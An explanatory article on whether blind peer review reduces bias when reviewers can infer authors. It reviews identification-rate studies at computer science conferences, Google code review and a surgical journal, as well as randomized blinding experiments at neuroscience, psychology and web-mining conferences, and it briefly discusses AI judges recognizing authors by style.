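# Does blinding reviewers work when they can infer who wrote the text?

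## What does blind review hide, and which biases is it meant to stop?

In blind review, evaluators judge work without being told who produced it. Journals, conferences and funding agencies use it in peer review, in which researchers read manuscripts or proposals from others in their field and advise an editor or a panel on what to accept. Blinding is meant to keep an author's fame, employer or sex from influencing the verdict. Critics have objected since the 1960s that a reviewer who knows the field will often try to guess the author anyway.

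The source of a piece of work is whoever produced it, which may be a person, a research group, an AI model or the company that built the model. A label is an explicit statement of the source shown to the evaluator, such as a name on a title page, a university address or the words "written by model X". Blinding means withholding the source's identity from the evaluator, and anonymizing means removing identifying information from the document.

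In single-blind review, the reviewer sees the author's name but the author doesn't see the reviewer's. In double-blind review, neither sees the other's name. The editor normally still knows both, as *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing*, a 2006 survey of the research by the computer scientist Snodgrass, points out. A few journals also hide authors from their editors. *No Peeking*, an article on blinding policies, gives the example of the philosophy journal *Ergo*. Practice varies widely by discipline. *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals* (Largent and Snodgrass, 2016) cites a survey of 553 journals in 18 disciplines, in which 58% used double-blind review, 37% used single-blind review and 5% let both sides know each other's names.

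### Where the practice came from

The practice of hiding authors' identities from reviewers began in American sociology. In June 1955 the *American Sociological Review* told contributors that, as an experiment, its assistant editors would judge papers "without name or institutional identification", and asked for a detachable cover page. *From Manuscript Evaluation to Article Valuation* (Pontille and Torny, 2015) traces what followed. The American Sociological Association applied the rule to all its journals in 1967, and other social sciences and the humanities took it up in the mid-1970s. Studies of reviewer bias helped the rule spread, as did women's groups in the learned societies, who pointed to the low acceptance rates of papers by women. The terms "single-blind" and "double-blind" came later, from clinical trials, where a double-blind design keeps both patients and researchers from knowing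 who got the drug.

Journals in physics, medicine and biology mostly declined to follow. One objection was that knowing who wrote a text helps reviewers assess it. A letter-writer in 1967 argued that an author's training and earlier work help a reader judge how reliable the author is, and editors added that reviewers' trust in an experiment rests partly on a laboratory's record and equipment. The other objection was that texts are hard to anonymize fully because authors cite their own work. Editors expected reviewers to guess who the author was and base their judgment on that guess, right or wrong. These are still the main objections.

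### What anonymizing removes

Either the author or the editorial office can anonymize a manuscript. An editor who only blanks out the title page has done very little. Removing self-citations takes more work, and finding every internal clue means going through the manuscript line by line. Authors know best which details would identify them, but Largent and Snodgrass note that some would rather the reviewer knew who they were.

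Under current rules, authors do most of the work of hiding their identities. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tells authors in its 2026 instructions to write about their own earlier papers in the third person and to leave out acknowledgements, grant numbers and links to public code. NASA, which calls double-blind review "dual-anonymous", gives worked examples in its *Dual-Anonymous Peer Review Guidelines for Proposers* of March 2025. In one, a team writes that "we concluded" something about a supernova remnant in a named 2014 paper, and proposes to compare new observations with "our first epoch obtained in 2007". The corrected text attributes the conclusion to "prior work [12]" and changes "our first epoch" to "a first epoch".

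The rewriting removes the claim of ownership but keeps the facts. Reference 12 still lists its authors' names, and an astronomer who works on that remnant may well remember who observed it in 2007. NASA acknowledges that some work is so specialized that reviewers may recognize the team, and it will still review such a proposal if the proposers followed the rules. ICML accepts that a reviewer could deduce the authors from a technical report online, and asks reviewers not to try to find out who they are. Watkins (2023), at the institute that runs the Hubble telescope, writes in *Dual-Anonymous Peer Review (DAPR)* that the aim is to make the team's identity "ambiguous" and that the procedure is not complete anonymity.

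NASA therefore also sets rules for panel discussions. Reviewers may not speculate about proposers' identities in front of the panel, and each panel has a "leveler", who does not assess the science and can stop a discussion that keeps shifting from the proposal to the people behind it.

### Three routes from the source to the verdict

Suppose Marta Kovač, a doctoral student at a small technical college, submits a paper on finding leaks in city water mains from pressure readings. On its merits, the paper deserves a 6 out of 10.

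Suppose the reviewer sees the author's name and college on the first page, expects little of work from that college, and gives the paper a 5. The printed name and college have influenced the score. Deleting the title page removes this influence entirely.

Now suppose the title page is gone. The paper uses readings from one town's network, and the reviewer knows that only Kovač's college has had access to them. Four of the references are to the same group's work. The reviewer works out where the paper comes from and gives it a 5, as before. This is the route through inferred identity, and even a vague or wrong inference can affect the mark. Guessing only that some student wrote the paper is enough to lower it, while a reviewer who wrongly credits the paper to a famous laboratory might give it a 7. To close this route, Kovač would have to remove the data source and the references, and then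 nobody could check the paper properly. How often human reviewers guess correctly varies by field and by counting method.

A different reviewer doesn't know who wrote the paper and doesn't try to guess. But English is Kovač's third language. She drops articles, writes in short, flat sentences and uses terms that are standard in her own country's engineering journals. The reviewer finds the paper hard to read and rates the method as less rigorous than it is. Authors with Kovač's background will lose marks this way on average, so who wrote the paper still affects the verdict, through the wording alone. Telling reviewers not to guess the author will not prevent this, because it happens without any guessing. Only rewriting the prose would prevent it, and ICML and NASA ask for neutral phrasing only where the text would point to its authors.

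Wording is also a difficult case because it is partly fair to judge it. The neuroscience conference studied in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025) asked reviewers to consider clarity alongside significance, originality and relevance. Kovač's paper may deserve a low mark for clarity. The judgment becomes biased when clumsy sentences also lower the mark for the leak-detection method, which would find the same leaks however she described it.

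Each route requires a different test. To measure the effect of a label, a researcher keeps the text fixed and changes the name on it. To measure the effect of inference, the researcher records what blinded reviewers believe about the author and, ideally, changes that belief while keeping the text the same. To measure the effect of wording, the researcher rewrites the text, keeps its content and gives the reviewer no clue to the author. An experiment that only compares reviews with and without names measures what the label adds to the existing effects of inference and wording.

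### Why an evaluator would use a name

A gap in acceptance rates does not prove that anyone is judging papers by who wrote them. Snodgrass recounts an early study of *The Physical Review*, which between 1948 and 1956 accepted 91% of papers by physicists in the foremost departments and 72% of those from other universities. Reviewers may have favoured famous departments, or those departments may have sent better papers. In 1982 Peters and Ceci tried to rule out differences in quality by resubmitting twelve published psychology articles from prestigious departments to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and less prestigious institutions. Three were recognised as resubmissions, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. But Peters and Ceci did not send out a matching batch under the original names, so ordinary disagreement between reviewers could explain some of the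 rejections.

Uchida distinguishes four possible reasons why an author's name changes a score. The evaluator may dislike some authors or favour others, which economists call animus or taste-based discrimination. The evaluator may believe, accurately, that one group's work is better on average, and use the name to fill in what the text leaves uncertain. Or the evaluator may do this with an inaccurate belief. Finally, the evaluator may have an aim other than quality, such as picking authors who will give a lively talk or who would gain most from being accepted.

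Uchida writes the score that a reviewer gives when the name is visible as

S = δ₀ + δ₁·E[Q | x, v] + δ₂·E[A | x, v] − τ(x, v)

Here x is what the reviewer infers from the author list, and v is the rest of the submission. E[Q | x, v] is the quality the reviewer expects given both, E[A | x, v] is how well the reviewer expects the submission to serve other aims, and τ is everything else, including animus. The δ terms are weights. If two submissions have identical content v but different authors, the gap between their scores has four parts: the true difference in expected quality, the reviewer's error about that difference, the difference on other aims, and the remainder. A blinded reviewer sees v but not the author list.

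Discrimination that comes from dislike is hard to tell apart from discrimination that comes from mistaken beliefs. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2020) ran a hiring experiment in which people acting as employers offered American workers lower wages than Indian workers, although the two groups did equally well on the task. When asked, the employers said they expected the Americans to do much worse, though their offers would usually be read as a sign of dislike. Once they were told the true averages, they adjusted their offers accordingly. The researchers also reviewed 105 economics papers on discrimination and found that fewer than 7% had tested whether beliefs were accurate, so some of the discrimination that the literature attributes to dislike probably comes from mistaken beliefs.

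Blinding should stop reviewers from acting on animus towards an author, and doing so loses no information about the text's quality. It should also stop them from acting on inaccurate beliefs. This is usually a clear gain, but when a belief exaggerates a real difference, blinding discards the true part along with the exaggeration.

Blinding is harder to justify when reviewers' beliefs about authors are accurate. If a laboratory's experiments nearly always hold up, its name is evidence that the next one will, and blinding takes that evidence away from the reviewer. Fairness can still be a reason to hide the name, since Kovač's paper should not lose a point because of the average quality of papers from her college. Snodgrass sets out the argument for double-blind review in terms of fairness, saying that a paper should be judged on whether it is correct, insightful and an advance. But hiding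 names does remove useful information, and the loss should be greatest where the text gives reviewers the least evidence of its quality. Uchida's conference was a fair place to look for this loss, because reviewers there saw only a two-page summary of each paper. Even so, blind scores predicted citations five years later as well as scores given with names did, and the data rule out an average loss of more than about five citations per accepted paper.

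Other aims are a matter of policy. A conference may reasonably care whether the speaker is good. Most of the gap between students and senior authors at Uchida's conference came from reviewers' beliefs about such things, mainly how engaging the talk would be, and some came from mistaken beliefs about quality. Neither explained the gap between highly ranked and lower-ranked institutions, which is consistent with animus but also with aims that Uchida did not ask about.

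An organizer can avoid some of the drawbacks of blinding by choosing when to reveal applicants' names. NASA has panels rate every proposal blind first, then gives them a page on the expertise and equipment of each top-rated team. The panel uses the page to check that the team can do the work, and is not allowed to raise a proposal's rating because the team is impressive.

Some biases in peer review don't depend on who wrote the paper. Largent and Snodgrass list prejudice by sex, race and status, which an author's name can trigger, but they also list preferences for positive results, for the reviewer's own school of thought and for findings that fit accepted theory. A reviewer who distrusts null results will still distrust them when the paper is anonymous.

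### Stylometry and AI judges

Attribution is working out the source of an unsigned text from the text itself. Stylometry does this using measurable writing habits, such as word choice, punctuation and sentence length. These habits remain in the text after an author deletes every name and self-citation, so a program with enough writing samples to compare may identify the author even when a human reviewer finds no clues.

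An AI judge is a language model used to score outputs or choose between them. Developers use AI judges to compare models, and people are starting to use the same kind of system to review human work. For 2026, ICML planned to let authors submit drafts to a reasoning model for feedback before the deadline. An AI judge is easy to blind in one respect, since it sees no label unless someone gives it one.

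The other two routes remain. A model that has read a lot of text may recognize an author or another model by style, or may rate some phrasing highly without recognizing who wrote it. The same model can also write an answer and then grade it, and may prefer its own. Journals try to rule out the equivalent by never sending authors their own manuscripts to review.

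## How often do human reviewers work out who the author is?

In 2016, three computer science conferences with double-blind review added an optional question to their review forms. The conferences were OOPSLA and PLDI, which cover programming languages, and ASE, which covers automated software engineering. Reviewers could say whether they thought they knew at least one of the authors and, if so, who it was and how they could tell. Only the committee chairs could see the answers. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) counted the answers in 2,819 reviews.

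Reviewers guessed who the authors were in 628 reviews, and named at least one author correctly in about 484 of them. That is 77% of the reviews with a guess, but only 17% of all reviews. The 17% is the identification rate, which is the share of all reviews in which the evaluator correctly names the source, counting a review with no guess as a failure.

| Conference | Reviews | Reviews with a guess | Share of guesses that were right | Identification rate | Papers with at least one right guess |
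|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | 1,029 | 13.6% | 72.1% | 9.8% | 24.6% |
| OOPSLA | 636 | 30.0% | 85.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| PLDI | 1,154 | 25.7% | 74.1% | 19.1% | 44.1% |

Of every 100 PLDI reviews, 74 offered no guess at who wrote the paper, 19 guessed correctly and 7 guessed wrong. Most guesses were right, but most reviews contained no right guess, because reviewers chose when to guess. A reviewer who recognized a dataset would write down a name, and one with no idea would leave the box empty. The high accuracy therefore applies to papers that reviewers found easy, and it would fall if they had to give a name for every paper.

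Reviewers wrote down a guess at who the author was in 22% of reviews. That figure includes wrong guesses, which can also bias a verdict. Nobody recorded vaguer impressions of the author.

An author also has more than one reviewer to worry about. Every paper had at least three reviews, and at OOPSLA half of the papers had at least one reviewer who named an author correctly. If each of a paper's n reviewers independently has a probability q of identifying an author, the probability that at least one of them does is

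1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

PLDI papers had four reviews on average. If each reviewer had an independent 19% chance of correctly guessing who wrote the paper, about 57% of papers would have had at least one reviewer who knew. The actual figure was 44%, because the right guesses clustered on the same papers. About 13% of PLDI papers drew three or more guesses, and those papers accounted for 40% of all the guesses. Across the three conferences, guesses were also right more often when several reviewers guessed about the same paper. A minority of papers were easy to recognize, and blinding worked better for the rest than the average suggests.

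Reviewers rated their own expertise on each paper, and at all three conferences experts guessed more often. At PLDI, experts guessed in 34% of their reviews, and reviewers who called themselves informed outsiders guessed in 20%. Experts' guesses were significantly more accurate only at PLDI, where 74% were right, compared with 49% for outsiders. Even with equal accuracy, reviewers who guess more often identify more authors. Multiplying the PLDI guess and accuracy rates shows that experts identified an author in 25% of their reviews and outsiders in just under 10%. A conference that assigns papers to experts therefore gives up some anonymity.

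The rates could be too low or too high. A reviewer who knew the author could leave the question blank, and 17% of OOPSLA's committee didn't take part. But the question may have prompted guesses from some reviewers who would otherwise not have thought about who the author was, and one right name among several guesses counted as a success. Le Goues and colleagues also point out that they all support double-blind review and that supporters chaired all three conferences.

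Older studies mostly found higher identification rates. Largent and Snodgrass collected studies from 1978 to 2009 in which blinding worked 53% to 79% of the time. The researchers who ran those studies counted in different ways. The 53% comes from a public health journal whose reviewers claimed to know the author or institution in the other 47% of cases. They were right in 84% of those cases, so they correctly identified the author or institution 39% of the time.

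### Familiarity and the number of candidates

Programmers at Google recognize each other's work far more often than academics do. Before a change enters the company's shared code, another engineer has to review and approve it. In early 2019, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues had 300 engineers review changes with a browser extension that hid the author's name (*Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*). After each approval, the extension asked how certain they were who the author was, and anyone at least somewhat certain had to give a name. In normal reviews, the engineers named the right person 76.6% of the time and the wrong person 2.1% of the time. They were uncertain in the other 21.3%.

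Google has a second kind of review, for engineers who have not yet shown that they know the company's standards for a language such as Java. They need approval from somebody who has, and the review system picks that person at random from a company-wide queue, which holds hundreds of reviewers for popular languages. These reviewers correctly named the author in only 24 of 526 cases (4.6%), and in eight of the 24 the author had contacted them.

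The extension hid the same information in both kinds of review, so the gap must come mainly from what the reviewer already knew. In a normal review the author usually picks a teammate, who has heard in meetings what everyone is working on, while a reviewer from the queue has probably never met the author.

Reviewers can also identify an author more easily when fewer people could have written the text. Suppose a change contains a way of writing tests that one engineer in twenty uses. In a team of eight, probably only one person fits. Among 2,000 engineers, about a hundred do, so the clue is nearly useless. If Marta Kovač had used a public dataset instead of one that only one college could see, hundreds of people could have written the paper on leaking water mains. The effects of familiarity and the number of candidates can't be separated in Google's figures, because a teammate is both well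 known to the reviewer and one of very few people who could have made the change.

An academic reviewer typically knows the author less well than a teammate does, but better than a stranger from the queue does. Largent and Snodgrass describe a trial at five biomedical journals in which blinding failed more often when the reviewer was familiar with the author. The difference between Google's results and those of the 2016 conferences is also partly due to method. Google's extension displayed its question about the author after every approval, while the conferences let reviewers skip theirs.

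Sending work to strangers would protect anonymity but could make reviews less useful. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite research at Microsoft in which reviewers who had worked with the code before gave more useful comments on it. They suggest starting with changes that need little background knowledge, such as those that go to the random queue or contributions from newcomers to an open-source project.

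### What gives an author away

Reviewers at ASE who guessed who wrote a paper gave their reasons. They cited the paper's topic 75 times, and a telltale reference to earlier work, a dataset or source code 31 times. In 21 cases they had read or reviewed a draft before, and in three they had heard a talk. The review forms at OOPSLA and PLDI included a specific question about citations. Reviewers said that citations had revealed the authors in 37% of the reviews with a guess at OOPSLA and 44% at PLDI.

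None of those answers mentions the way the paper was written, but a journal of heart and chest surgery did ask about that. From July 2017 a secretary anonymized its manuscripts, and the review form asked reviewers whether they had an idea where each one came from, and why. *Efficiency of Author Anonymization in Peer Review*, by Heinemann, Boening and colleagues, reports the answers for 1,735 manuscripts up to November 2024, with an average of two reviewers each. At least one reviewer had an idea for 525 manuscripts, and 40 of those guesses were wrong. So a reviewer guessed correctly for about 485 manuscripts, or 28%. The rate per review must be lower, since often only one of the two reviewers will have guessed correctly.

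The reviewers gave 597 reasons for their guesses. They pointed to faulty anonymization 232 times, the references 172 times, their own familiarity with the work 146 times, and characteristic language 47 times (8%). Even if each of those 47 reasons concerned a different manuscript, wording helped reviewers guess the origin of fewer than 3% of all the manuscripts.

Better anonymization would remove some of the other clues. *Peer review practices by medical imaging journals* cites a study of two radiology journals in which 34% of submitted manuscripts contained details that revealed or might reveal the authors or their institutions, such as initials in the text or a hospital's name in a figure. But some reviewers can still identify an author without such clues. Largent and Snodgrass report a survey of six psychology journals in which 35.6% of reviewers correctly named an author. The figure was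 still 25.7% when the researchers excluded cases where somebody had left in a title page or an author had written "in our earlier work".

Reviewers are wrong more often when they guess from familiarity with the work than when they guess from faulty anonymization, such as a name left in the text. At the surgical journal, half of the 40 wrong guesses came from reviewers who believed they knew the work. Reviewers who gave this reason were wrong about one time in seven, compared with about one in 39 for faulty anonymization. Several times at the 2016 conferences, committee members also told the chairs that they had been sure a colleague on the committee wrote a paper, but had been wrong.

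At Google, reviewers mostly relied on context to guess who the author was. Just over half of the reasons they gave were the part of the codebase that the change affected, or the nature of the change. Another 24% involved earlier contact between author and reviewer, such as a chat message about the fix, which editing the text can't hide. The questionnaire included "language, programming style, etc" in the option about the nature of the change, so the share due to style alone is unknown. It was probably small, because Google prescribes a common coding style and automatic tools catch most departures from it.

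Reviewers mainly recognize authors by what they work on, what they cite and what the reviewer has heard elsewhere. All of these studies rely on reviewers' own explanations, and a reviewer who half-recognizes an author's voice might attribute the guess to the topic. But when the surgical journal offered style as an answer, few reviewers chose it. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model, which appeared to narrow down the likely authors mainly by research focus and framing. Rewriting an author's sentences would do little to stop a human reviewer from guessing the name.

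### Searching online

A reviewer who can't tell who wrote a paper can often look it up, because many researchers post a preprint, a public version with their names on it, before or during the review. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed reviewers at two double-blind conferences in 2021, ICML and the smaller EC, which covers economics and computation. They asked reviewers whether they had searched the internet for any of their assigned papers, not counting papers they had come across by accident. Of those who replied, 36% at ICML and 42% at EC said yes.

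Only 16% of ICML's reviewers replied, against 51% at EC, and people who had searched may have been more reluctant to answer. The share who searched is also not the share who identified an author, since a reviewer who looked up one paper out of several counts as having searched, and the survey didn't ask whether the search succeeded. Public versions are easy to find, though. In a 2011 test described by Largent and Snodgrass, people with a search engine took 24 to 62 seconds to identify economics papers that had appeared as working papers or at conferences.

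Some reviewers don't need to search for a paper because they have already seen it. Rastogi and colleagues found that about 36% of ICML's submissions were online before the end of the review process. When they asked ICML reviewers about assigned papers that were online, reviewers said in 8.4% of their answers that they had already seen the paper outside the review process. The figure was 20.5% at EC, where they asked about papers close to a reviewer's interests but assigned to someone else. They suggest that EC's smaller and more closely knit community explains the difference.

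Prominent authors lose their anonymity more often. At ICML, reviewers had seen 10.9% of the preprints with an author from a top-ten institution and 7.2% of the others. Researchers from highly ranked institutions were also somewhat more likely to post a preprint. Blinding therefore hides famous authors less well than unknown ones, even though it is meant to remove the influence of famous names.

Preprints have become much more common since 2021, at least in research on language technology. Until February 2024, the Association for Computational Linguistics did not let authors post papers between a month before the submission deadline and the decision. Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026), in *The Double Bind*, checked nearly 47,000 papers from the association's venues. The share with a preprint online during review rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 47.8% in 2025. The share was 52% for the 50 institutions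 that publish most and 36% for those ranked below 250th. The identification rates from 2016 are probably too low for fields like this one today.

### Do identified papers fare better?

If reviewers favour authors they recognize, then papers whose authors they identified should do better. Le Goues and colleagues compared acceptance rates:

| Conference | No reviewer guessed | At least one right guess | All guesses wrong |
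|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | 21.2% | 22.0% | 23.0% |
| OOPSLA | 20.7% | 31.6% | 25.0% |
| PLDI | 6.8% | 22.3% | 25.0% |

At ASE, guessing made no difference to how well papers did. At OOPSLA and PLDI, papers with a correct guess did significantly better than papers with no guess, and at PLDI the gap was more than threefold. But PLDI also accepted a quarter of the papers for which every guess was wrong, and a correct guess can't have helped those. Either reviewers were generous because they wrongly credited the work to someone they admired, or the guesses had no influence and reviewers were just more likely to make one when a paper was good.

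Le Goues and colleagues lean towards a version of the second explanation, in which reviewers who liked a paper may have been quicker to connect it with a known researcher and write down a name. Reviewers submitted their guess and their review on the same form, so nobody can tell whether they guessed the name or formed their opinion first.

The number of reviews may also have contributed to the gap, since each additional reviewer is another person who might guess the author. ASE papers averaged 3.1 reviews and showed no gap, while PLDI papers averaged 4.0 and showed the largest. If PLDI's committee requested extra reviews mainly for papers that might be accepted, weak papers would have received fewer guesses even if no reviewer cared who the author was.

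As at PLDI, the surgical journal accepted manuscripts more often when a reviewer had an idea of their origin. It accepted 223 of these 525 manuscripts (42.5%) and 426 of the other 1,210 (35.2%). Heinemann and colleagues report that manuscripts which stayed anonymous had the higher acceptance rate (z = −11.27), but their own counts contradict this.

They mistakenly compared shares of the accepted manuscripts instead of acceptance rates. Of the 649 accepted manuscripts, 426 had stayed anonymous and 223 had not, and a test on those two shares gives exactly the published 11.27. But anonymous manuscripts made up 70% of everything the journal sent to reviewers, so with equal acceptance rates they would have made up about 453 of the 649 acceptances rather than 426. A test on the acceptance rates gives z = 2.9 in favour of the identified manuscripts, a gap that chance would produce less than once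 in a hundred times.

That still doesn't prove that recognition helped. Reviewers recognize a well-established surgical team more easily because it publishes more, cites more of its own work and gives more talks, and its manuscripts may also be better. The 525 also include the 40 wrong guesses.

Google's experiment shows how comparing reviewers who are certain of the author with those who are not can mislead. Compared with the weeks before the study, reviewers spent 34% longer on a change when they were very certain who had written it, and 16% less time when they were uncertain. They also wrote fewer and shorter comments when uncertain. Murphy-Hill and colleagues doubted that knowing the author had made reviewers more thorough, so they asked 15 engineers who had often been uncertain why they might have commented less. Of the 14 who replied, only one said that not knowing the author was the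 reason. Several explained that the changes were small clean-ups, library upgrades or boilerplate, which almost anybody could have written and which needed little comment. The researchers concluded that the two groups of changes were too different to compare.

Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) examined about 5,000 submissions from 2019 and 2020 to ICLR, another machine learning conference. Papers with a preprint online during review had a higher acceptance rate than those without among the best-known authors, but a lower one among the least-known. We would expect this pattern if reviewers looked at the names, but the researchers stress that it is only a correlation and that authors may choose to post their more polished papers.

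Comparing papers with the same reviewer scores is one way to allow for quality. Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) did this in *An Open Review of OpenReview* for ICLR 2020, where area chairs make the final decision after reading the reviews. For papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell, having a preprint online was associated with a better chance of acceptance, equivalent to 0.67 extra points on the average score. For other universities, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. The result is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose these three universities after finding in the same data that area chairs seemed to favour them.

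Pranav and colleagues had more direct evidence, because reviewers in their data reported whether they knew the authors. For papers from the institutions that publish most, reviewers who knew the authors gave scores 0.43 standard deviations higher. There was no such difference for papers from other institutions. Prestige bias would produce this pattern, because knowing who wrote a paper would raise its score only if the author was prestigious. The pattern would also appear if reviewers tended to know the people at leading institutions who do the best work. Separating these explanations requires randomly assigning which reviewers see the names, as several journals and conferences have done.

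## Does hiding names change verdicts even though some reviewers can guess?

When an organizer randomly chooses which reviewers see the author's name, the two groups differ only by chance and by whether they saw the name. Any systematic difference in their scores therefore comes from seeing the name.

This comparison remains valid when reviewers guess, because the organizer keeps every blinded reviewer in the blinded group, including those who identified the author. Suppose one blinded reviewer in five recognizes Marta Kovač's college from the water-pressure readings and takes a point off, just as a reviewer with the title page would. Those low marks stay in the blinded average and reduce the measured benefit of blinding. They should, because some reviewers would also guess if a conference adopted blind review. Medical researchers do the same when they compare everyone they gave a drug with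 everyone they gave a placebo, whether or not the patients took their pills.

A clear difference between the groups therefore means that hiding names changes verdicts even when some reviewers guess. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the reviewers may have had no bias to remove, or so many may have guessed correctly that few were really blinded.

Researchers usually measure how far one group of authors outscores another when reviewers see names, and again when names are hidden. If the gap is smaller without names, the names caused part of it. The remaining gap could come from better papers, correct guesses about who wrote them, or the wording.

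### Students and institutions at a neuroscience conference

Uchida ran one of the most careful of these experiments at Cosyne, a yearly conference on computational neuroscience whose reviewers score each submission from 1 to 10. For the 2020 meeting, Uchida randomly assigned 126 reviewers to work blind and 119 to see the authors' names on every submission they reviewed. Each of the 657 submissions went to two reviewers from each group, chosen at random from those who covered its subfield. All four read the same anonymized two-page summary, and the two who weren't blind also got a list of authors. Reviewers knew that the conference was using both kinds of review, but not that this was an experiment.

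The table gives the gaps in average score. The applicant is the person who submitted the work and would present it, and the lab head is the senior researcher behind it.

| Groups compared | Gap with names | Gap when blind | Adjusted p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-students over students | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Top-20 institutions over lower-ranked ones | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Male over female applicants | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
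| Male over female lab heads | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

Blinding removed about two thirds of the gap between students and more senior applicants. Students' scores barely moved, averaging 5.73 with names and 5.74 without, while senior applicants' scores fell from 6.26 to 5.92. It looks as if showing names raised senior applicants' scores without lowering students'. But blinding may also make reviewers harsher in general, in which case it helped students and the harshness cancelled out their gain. Both explanations imply the same acceptances at a conference that takes the highest-scoring papers, because only the gap matters there.

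The gap between institutions narrowed by about a third. Reviewers in the named group saw names but not affiliations, so an author's institution could influence them only if they already knew where the author worked. Blinding might have a larger effect at a journal that normally shows reviewers the author's university as well.

A researcher who tests four gaps has four chances of finding one that narrowed by luck, and the adjusted p-values account for this. Uchida's abstract reports significant changes for students and for institutions. The student result is below the usual threshold of 0.05 when tested alone, but just above it after the adjustment. The institution result is weaker. In a regression that accounts for differences between individual papers and reviewers, the gap narrows by 0.29 points with a standard error of 0.15, which is borderline even before any adjustment. Cosyne therefore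 provides fairly good evidence that showing names hurts students relative to their seniors, but only suggestive evidence about institutions.

Uchida also checked how much the results depended on reviewers being able to identify authors. Research assistants searched for every submission during the review period and found 106 of them online. Without those papers, the reduction in the student gap was 0.29 points, compared with 0.31 in the full sample, and remained significant. The reduction in the institution gap fell from 0.29 to 0.20 and was no longer significant. Blind reviewers were also given the option to name the lab head, and they did so correctly in 15% of blind reviews. When Uchida excluded those reviews, the reduction in the student gap rose to 0.37, while the reduction in the institution gap was 0.26 and again not significant.

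Blinding helped students more than it helped lower-ranked institutions, and leaks don't seem to explain the difference. A reviewer who correctly guesses the lab head learns the institution but not whether a student submitted the paper, so leaks could have hidden a large institution effect. If they had, removing the leaky papers and reviews should have made that effect bigger, but it got slightly smaller in both checks. Neither check is decisive, because the papers that reviewers can find or recognize are not a random selection.

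Much of the remaining institution gap probably reflects differences in the submissions. Five years later, those from top-20 institutions averaged 33 citations and those from lower-ranked institutions averaged 20. Some of that difference may be due to prestige, which can also influence whom researchers cite. Students' submissions had fewer citations than those of their seniors, 23 against 28, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

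A change in score affects an author only if it changes whether the paper is accepted. Cosyne accepted 61% of submissions that year using all four scores, so Uchida worked out which papers would have been accepted on the named scores alone and on the blind scores alone. Students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to get in than non-students from similar institutions with names shown, and 1 point less likely under blind review. The institution gap would have barely changed, from 18 points to 17, because blinding mostly affected the scores of papers from top institutions that were well above the acceptance threshold anyway. If the conference had accepted only 30%, blinding would have cut the institution gap from 17 points to about 7. Blinding could therefore reduce this gap more at a selective journal than at a conference that accepts most submissions.

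Blind review would also have replaced 30% of the papers that named review accepted. Uchida estimates that about 25 of those 30 percentage points came from reviewers disagreeing about the same paper, as they would have under either system.

A submission that ranked 10 percentile points higher in its reviewers' scores ranked 2.6 points higher in citations five years later, whether or not those reviewers had seen names. When submissions were ranked by publication, weighted by the journal's standing, the figures were 2.2 points for blind scores and 1.8 for named ones, too close to tell apart. Acceptance might itself have increased a paper's citations, but Uchida compared papers just above and just below the acceptance cutoff and found no significant effect. Uchida's upper limit on the harm from blinding was a loss of about five citations per accepted paper. The average submission had only 26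 citations, so a loss of a tenth would have gone undetected.

Blinding also didn't seem to make reviewers careless. Their comments were about as long as those of reviewers who saw names, and the 103 reviewers who answered a question about it afterwards reported spending about as much time on each paper.

### Mixed results at a psychology conference

In a very similar experiment, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) obtained both single-blind and double-blind reviews for 530 submissions to the annual conference of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. Reviewers who saw names favoured submissions with more senior coauthors, much as at Cosyne. But they also favoured first authors who were PhD students or research scientists, whereas showing names at Cosyne had put students at a disadvantage.

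The two results can both be right. Knowing that an author is a student may make a reviewer more doubtful or more encouraging, and the customs of the two fields may differ. Cosyne's reviewers expected less engaging talks from students and didn't think students would benefit more than others from presenting. Reviewers at the psychology conference may have thought otherwise. Pleskac and colleagues found that an author's characteristics didn't predict how good the talks were. If the same is true in neuroscience, Cosyne's reviewers were marking students down for a fault they didn't have. However, the finding covers only submissions that the organizers had accepted as talks, and the weakest speakers may already have been rejected.

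Compared with blind reviewers, reviewers who saw names also rated submissions with Asian first authors lower relative to those with White first authors. At Cosyne, blinding raised Asian applicants' relative scores by about 0.17 points, but the standard error was 0.15, so Uchida's data neither confirm nor contradict this finding.

Only 40% of the submissions that one system rated highest were also among the highest rated in the other. But two committees that follow the same rules also disagree. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe a test at NIPS, a machine learning conference, which sent some papers through two parallel committees. They report that a second committee would have accepted between 38% and 64% of the papers the first accepted. An overlap of 40% is near the bottom of that range, so ordinary disagreement, rather than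 blinding, could account for most or all of the mismatch. Pleskac and colleagues also attribute part of it to noise.

Neither system was better at finding good work. Ratings made with and without names predicted eventual publication and judges' scores for the posters about equally well. Neither set of ratings predicted the quality of the talks, the number of questions or the size of the audience. As at Cosyne, reviewers used the names, but this did not make their ratings more accurate.

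### Famous authors and big employers

Tomkins and colleagues found larger effects than either of these experiments did, though their method has drawn more criticism. WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, had always used single-blind review. For 2017 the organizers randomly split the programme committee in two and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't, though 47 papers received only three reviews. The comparison covered only the scores given before everyone saw the names and discussed the papers.

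Names affected the process before anyone had read a paper. WSDM's reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and those who saw names bid for 22% fewer. Their bids also leaned towards papers from top universities and companies.

To measure bias, the researchers estimated each paper's quality from its average blind score, then tested whether reviewers who saw names were more likely to recommend acceptance than that estimate predicted. A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63, a top-50 university by 1.58, and an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. A paper with a 20% chance of a positive review would have a 29% chance with a famous author, 28% with a top-50 university and 34% with one of the four companies.

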